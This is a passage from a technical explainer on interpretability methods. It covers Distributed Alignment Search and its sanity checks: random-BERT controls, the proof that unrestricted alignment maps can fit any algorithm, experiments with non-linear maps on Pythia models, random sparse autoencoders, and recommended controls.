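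*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* (Sheng, 2026) repeats this experiment on a random BERT, which the original study did not do. Sheng published the results on a personal website, without peer review. The replication on the trained model reached IIAs of 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952 in three runs, and Sheng compares the best of these with several controls.

| Network | Target of the search | IIA |
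|---|---|---|
| Trained BERT | Correct algorithm | 0.952 |
| Random BERT, 64 dimensions per variable | Correct algorithm | 0.360 |
| Random BERT, 128 dimensions per variable | Correct algorithm | 0.385 |
| Random BERT, 256 dimensions per variable | Correct algorithm | 0.393 |
| Trained BERT | Correct algorithm with shuffled answers | 0.507 |
| Trained BERT | Two variables unrelated to the sentences | 0.503 |

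The tests with wrong targets are good evidence that a rotation can't produce just any result on this model. On new examples, no method could predict answers unrelated to the input, so scores near 0.50 are unsurprising. The training loss is more informative. It fell to 77 for the correct algorithm but stayed at 680 and 2,373 for the wrong targets, so the search could not fit the wrong answers even on its own training data. Sheng notes that these targets were obviously wrong and that a plausible but incorrect algorithm would be a harder test.

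### A head that gives only one answer

The low scores on the random BERT are harder to interpret. They could mean that the network has no suitable structure, or only that its random head never gives some of the required answers. Suppose z is +1 or −1 and the head computes

logit = 3 + 0.1z.

The logit is always positive, so the head gives the same answer to every input. Swapping z changes the logit from 3.1 to 2.9, or the reverse, but never changes the answer. If each answer is predicted half the time, IIA is 50%, even though the representation contains z and the logit depends on it. If we subtracted the average logit, 3, before reading off the answer, every swap would succeed.

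Sheng's random BERT may well give every input the same label. It scored an F1 of 0.333 on the task itself. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true positives it finds. If the data is split evenly between two labels and a model always gives the same one, its F1 is 0.667 for that label and 0 for the other, which average to 0.333.

The IIAs are also too low for random guessing between two labels, which should score close to 0.50, not 0.36. If Sheng's code also calculates IIA as an average F1, a head that always gives the same answer would again score about 0.333. The dashed line at 0.50 in Sheng's plots would then be the wrong baseline for the random network.

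Sheng also randomized the trained BERT one part at a time, starting at the output. The intervention was at layer 9, and the layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Randomized parts | Task F1 | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 9 to 11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Classifier and layers 7 to 11 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
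| Everything, including embeddings | 0.333 | 0.339 |

With only layer 11 and the classifier random, the unedited network seems to give one answer to everything, yet IIA is 0.682. Swaps must sometimes be able to push even a random head to its other answer. They probably can because the trained vectors at layer 9 differ a lot from one another. A swap with a rotation amounts to

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

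where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace. The edit can therefore never be larger than the distance between two vectors that the network actually produced. In a fully random BERT these vectors may be too similar for any swap to change the answer.

When only the classifier was random, IIA stayed at 0.947 while F1 fell to 0.760. Sheng takes this as a sign that the causal structure is in the representations rather than the final layer. But it also means that the edited network followed the algorithm better than the unedited network performed the task, so some of the IIA must come from the search compensating for a poor classifier.

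Sheng's results therefore count against the worry that a rotation can fit anything in a space of 768 dimensions, but they don't establish that a random BERT lacks the relevant structure. To find out, a researcher could train a new head on the random encoder until the combined system does the task, and then run DAS. A researcher could at least report how often a swap changes the answer at all.

### Why an unrestricted map can always succeed

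A rotation is a restricted kind of alignment map. In principle any invertible function would do, and networks may store some variables in ways that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction the test becomes empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite. This is true of texts and of digital images.
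2. The network never gives two inputs the same representation at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some vector that would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to assign a separate coordinate to each of the algorithm's variables, in the order the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

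Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task has alignment maps that reach 100% IIA, even if the network works nothing like that algorithm.

The proof builds the map as a kind of lookup table. Suppose we number all the sentences, and the base is sentence 42 and the source is sentence 17. The map can turn the base's representation into a vector whose every coordinate identifies sentence 42, and do the same for the source:

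base: (42, 42)

source: (17, 17)

Swapping the first coordinate gives (17, 42). No sentence has this code, so we can choose which vector the map turns it back into. From the code, we can identify the sentences used in the swap and work out what the algorithm would output. We then pick an unused vector for which the head gives that output. Assumption 3 guarantees that one exists. Doing this for every combination makes every swap succeed.

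The result here comes entirely from the map, because the person who builds it consults the algorithm and the head for each combination. The edited vector can also lie anywhere in the space, even far from the vectors the network normally produces. This is an extreme form of the earlier problem, where edits create vectors the model would not produce itself.

The assumptions are mostly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that random transformers almost surely satisfy the second if we ignore rounding, and Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem on invertibility covers trained ones as well. The third can fail for some rare words in a large vocabulary. The fifth excludes fully random networks, which don't solve the task. It is needed because when the source and the base are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual answer, so no map can correct that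 answer if it is wrong.

### Non-linear maps on random networks

Researchers choose different sentences for almost all swaps, so this exception hardly affects the score. The theorem leaves open whether a map trained on examples would do well on a random network, and Sutter and colleagues tested this.

Their non-linear map is a reversible network. Each of its layers splits a vector into two halves, a and b, and computes

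a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′),

where F and G are small trained networks. We can always undo this by subtracting G(a′) from b′ to get b, then F(b) from a′ to get a. The map is therefore invertible whatever F and G compute, and stacking more layers makes it more powerful.

They first returned to the task of comparing two pairs. On trained networks, a linear map did well in the first layer and much worse in the third, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The non-linear results therefore don't support the conclusion a researcher might draw from linear maps alone, that the network has finished with the two comparisons by layer three.

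On random networks, the most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs. The test used newly drawn inputs, so the map had not simply memorized its training examples. It had probably learned to compare the pairs itself, using information about the inputs that the random layer preserves.

They then used Pythia models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm picks the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Of the four models, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task.

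With the non-linear map, IIA was perfect on random versions of all four sizes. The algorithm could also be aligned, although less accurately, with the trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models. Those models can't do the task, so the algorithm can't explain how they do it.

The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialized one. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on. IIA with a linear map roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

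This makes the linear map look like the better tool. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. A linear map can also miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. More powerful maps would find them, but might also find algorithms the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. It is much like the older disagreement over simple and complex probes, and causal tests have not settled it.

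Failed searches also need careful interpretation. On the random 31-million-parameter model, the loss hardly moved between 4,000 and 6,000 training steps, then suddenly dropped. If the researchers had stopped at step 5,000, they would have reported that the algorithm didn't fit. They also checked five separately trained copies of the largest model and found no alignment for one copy that solves the task. They suspect the problem was in the search rather than the model. Sheng's searches ran for about 1,900 steps, though with a simpler kind of map.

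### New names and rival algorithms

Sutter and colleagues compare their proof to extreme overfitting, and caution that it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. In the task with two pairs, for example, the map for an algorithm that stores the first object unchanged had an IIA below 0.55 even on its 1.28 million training examples. When the map was trained on only 1,000 examples, its IIA on them was over 0.99. An IIA measured on the training data may therefore reflect little more than the size of the training set.

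The Pythia experiments had separate training and test sentences, but the same names appeared in both. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for testing, the non-linear map no longer worked on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still had perfect IIA, and the linear map's IIA was reasonably high.

Unlike the original test, this one separates the random model from the trained one. The result suggests that the map on the random model had learned facts about particular names, much as probes on random encoders learn labels for particular words. But a map on a random network can also do well on new inputs. In the task with two pairs, every test input was new, and the map still reached over 80%. A rule for comparing vectors applies to new vectors too, so a map that has learned it will pass the test.

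We can also ask whether IIA favours the right algorithm over a plausible rival. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they had chosen. In their task, A, B and C each state whether a pair of vectors is equal, and there are two ways to get the same answer:

(A and B) or (B and C)

B and (A or C).

One network was trained to store "A and B" and "B and C" in its second layer, and another to store B and "A or C". With linear maps, each network's own algorithm scored about 100% in that layer, while the other network's algorithm scored about 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. With non-linear maps, the two algorithms scored about equally well on each network.

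This is a harder test than shuffled answers, and linear maps pass it. But an algorithm that the network was not trained to use can still score 75%, compared with about 50% for leaving the base unchanged. A researcher who tested only that algorithm might take 75% as evidence that the network partly follows it. The score is much more informative alongside the score of a competing algorithm.

### Random dictionaries

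Sparse autoencoders, like the one used on the truth probe, have raised a similar problem. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the activity of random transformers. The features were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, according to automated measures of how well a short description predicts when a feature is active.

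This result weakens the case for treating interpretable features as learned, but it doesn't show whether a trained model uses them, because it doesn't involve a causal test. A random transformer preserves which words are in the text, so a feature might respond to one word and have an accurate description without having any role in a useful computation.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They froze those parts at random values and compared the resulting autoencoders with fully trained ones on the same pretrained language models. On one measure, causal editing, which tests whether changing features alters the model's output as intended, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

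The model in this experiment was trained, so the tie isn't evidence that the edited properties are unimportant to it. A large enough set of random directions will probably include some that overlap with the directions that matter, and the researcher can select those. A successful edit can therefore show that the output depends on something in the edited direction, but not that the autoencoder has found the units in which the model computes.

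Sheng contrasts these results with DAS and concludes that DAS "does not have this problem". But Sheng randomized the model, while Korznikov and colleagues randomized the tool, so the two checks are not equivalent. Randomizing the tool in DAS would mean leaving the rotation untrained and swapping a random subspace of the trained BERT. Geiger and colleagues ran something close to this when they replaced the learned rotation with the nearest set of individual units. IIA for the variables in their BERT algorithm fell to 0.51 or less, so the trained rotation makes a large difference on that model.

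### Choosing controls for a trained search

The control has to match the part of the method that could produce a false result. When researchers train an alignment map, restricting it to rotations is the best protection so far, though this may miss variables the model uses. If they have reason to use a more powerful map, they should run the same map on a random network and on a rival algorithm, with the same number of training examples and steps. A high score on the pretrained model is then informative only to the extent that it exceeds the scores from those two controls.

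The test inputs should contain new names or words as well as new sentences. In the Pythia experiment, a random model appeared to carry out the algorithm perfectly when the test sentences were new but the names were familiar. The researcher should also report the model's accuracy without any swap, because a high IIA for a model that can't do the task is a reason to distrust the map.

Training a head on a random encoder would avoid the problem of a head that gives only one answer, but Geiger and colleagues, Sheng, and Sutter and colleagues don't report using this setup with DAS. The test would also need a restricted map. Once the trained head solves the task, the system satisfies the assumption that fully random networks violate, and if the other four assumptions also hold, some unrestricted map is certain to reach 100%.

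A random encoder can preserve enough of the input for a new head to learn from, so the head may rely on the variable. A high IIA on such a system would therefore not necessarily be a false positive, even with a rotation. If the head can do the task, a high IIA would suggest that this kind of reliance doesn't require a pretrained encoder. A high IIA counts against the method when the network can't do the task.
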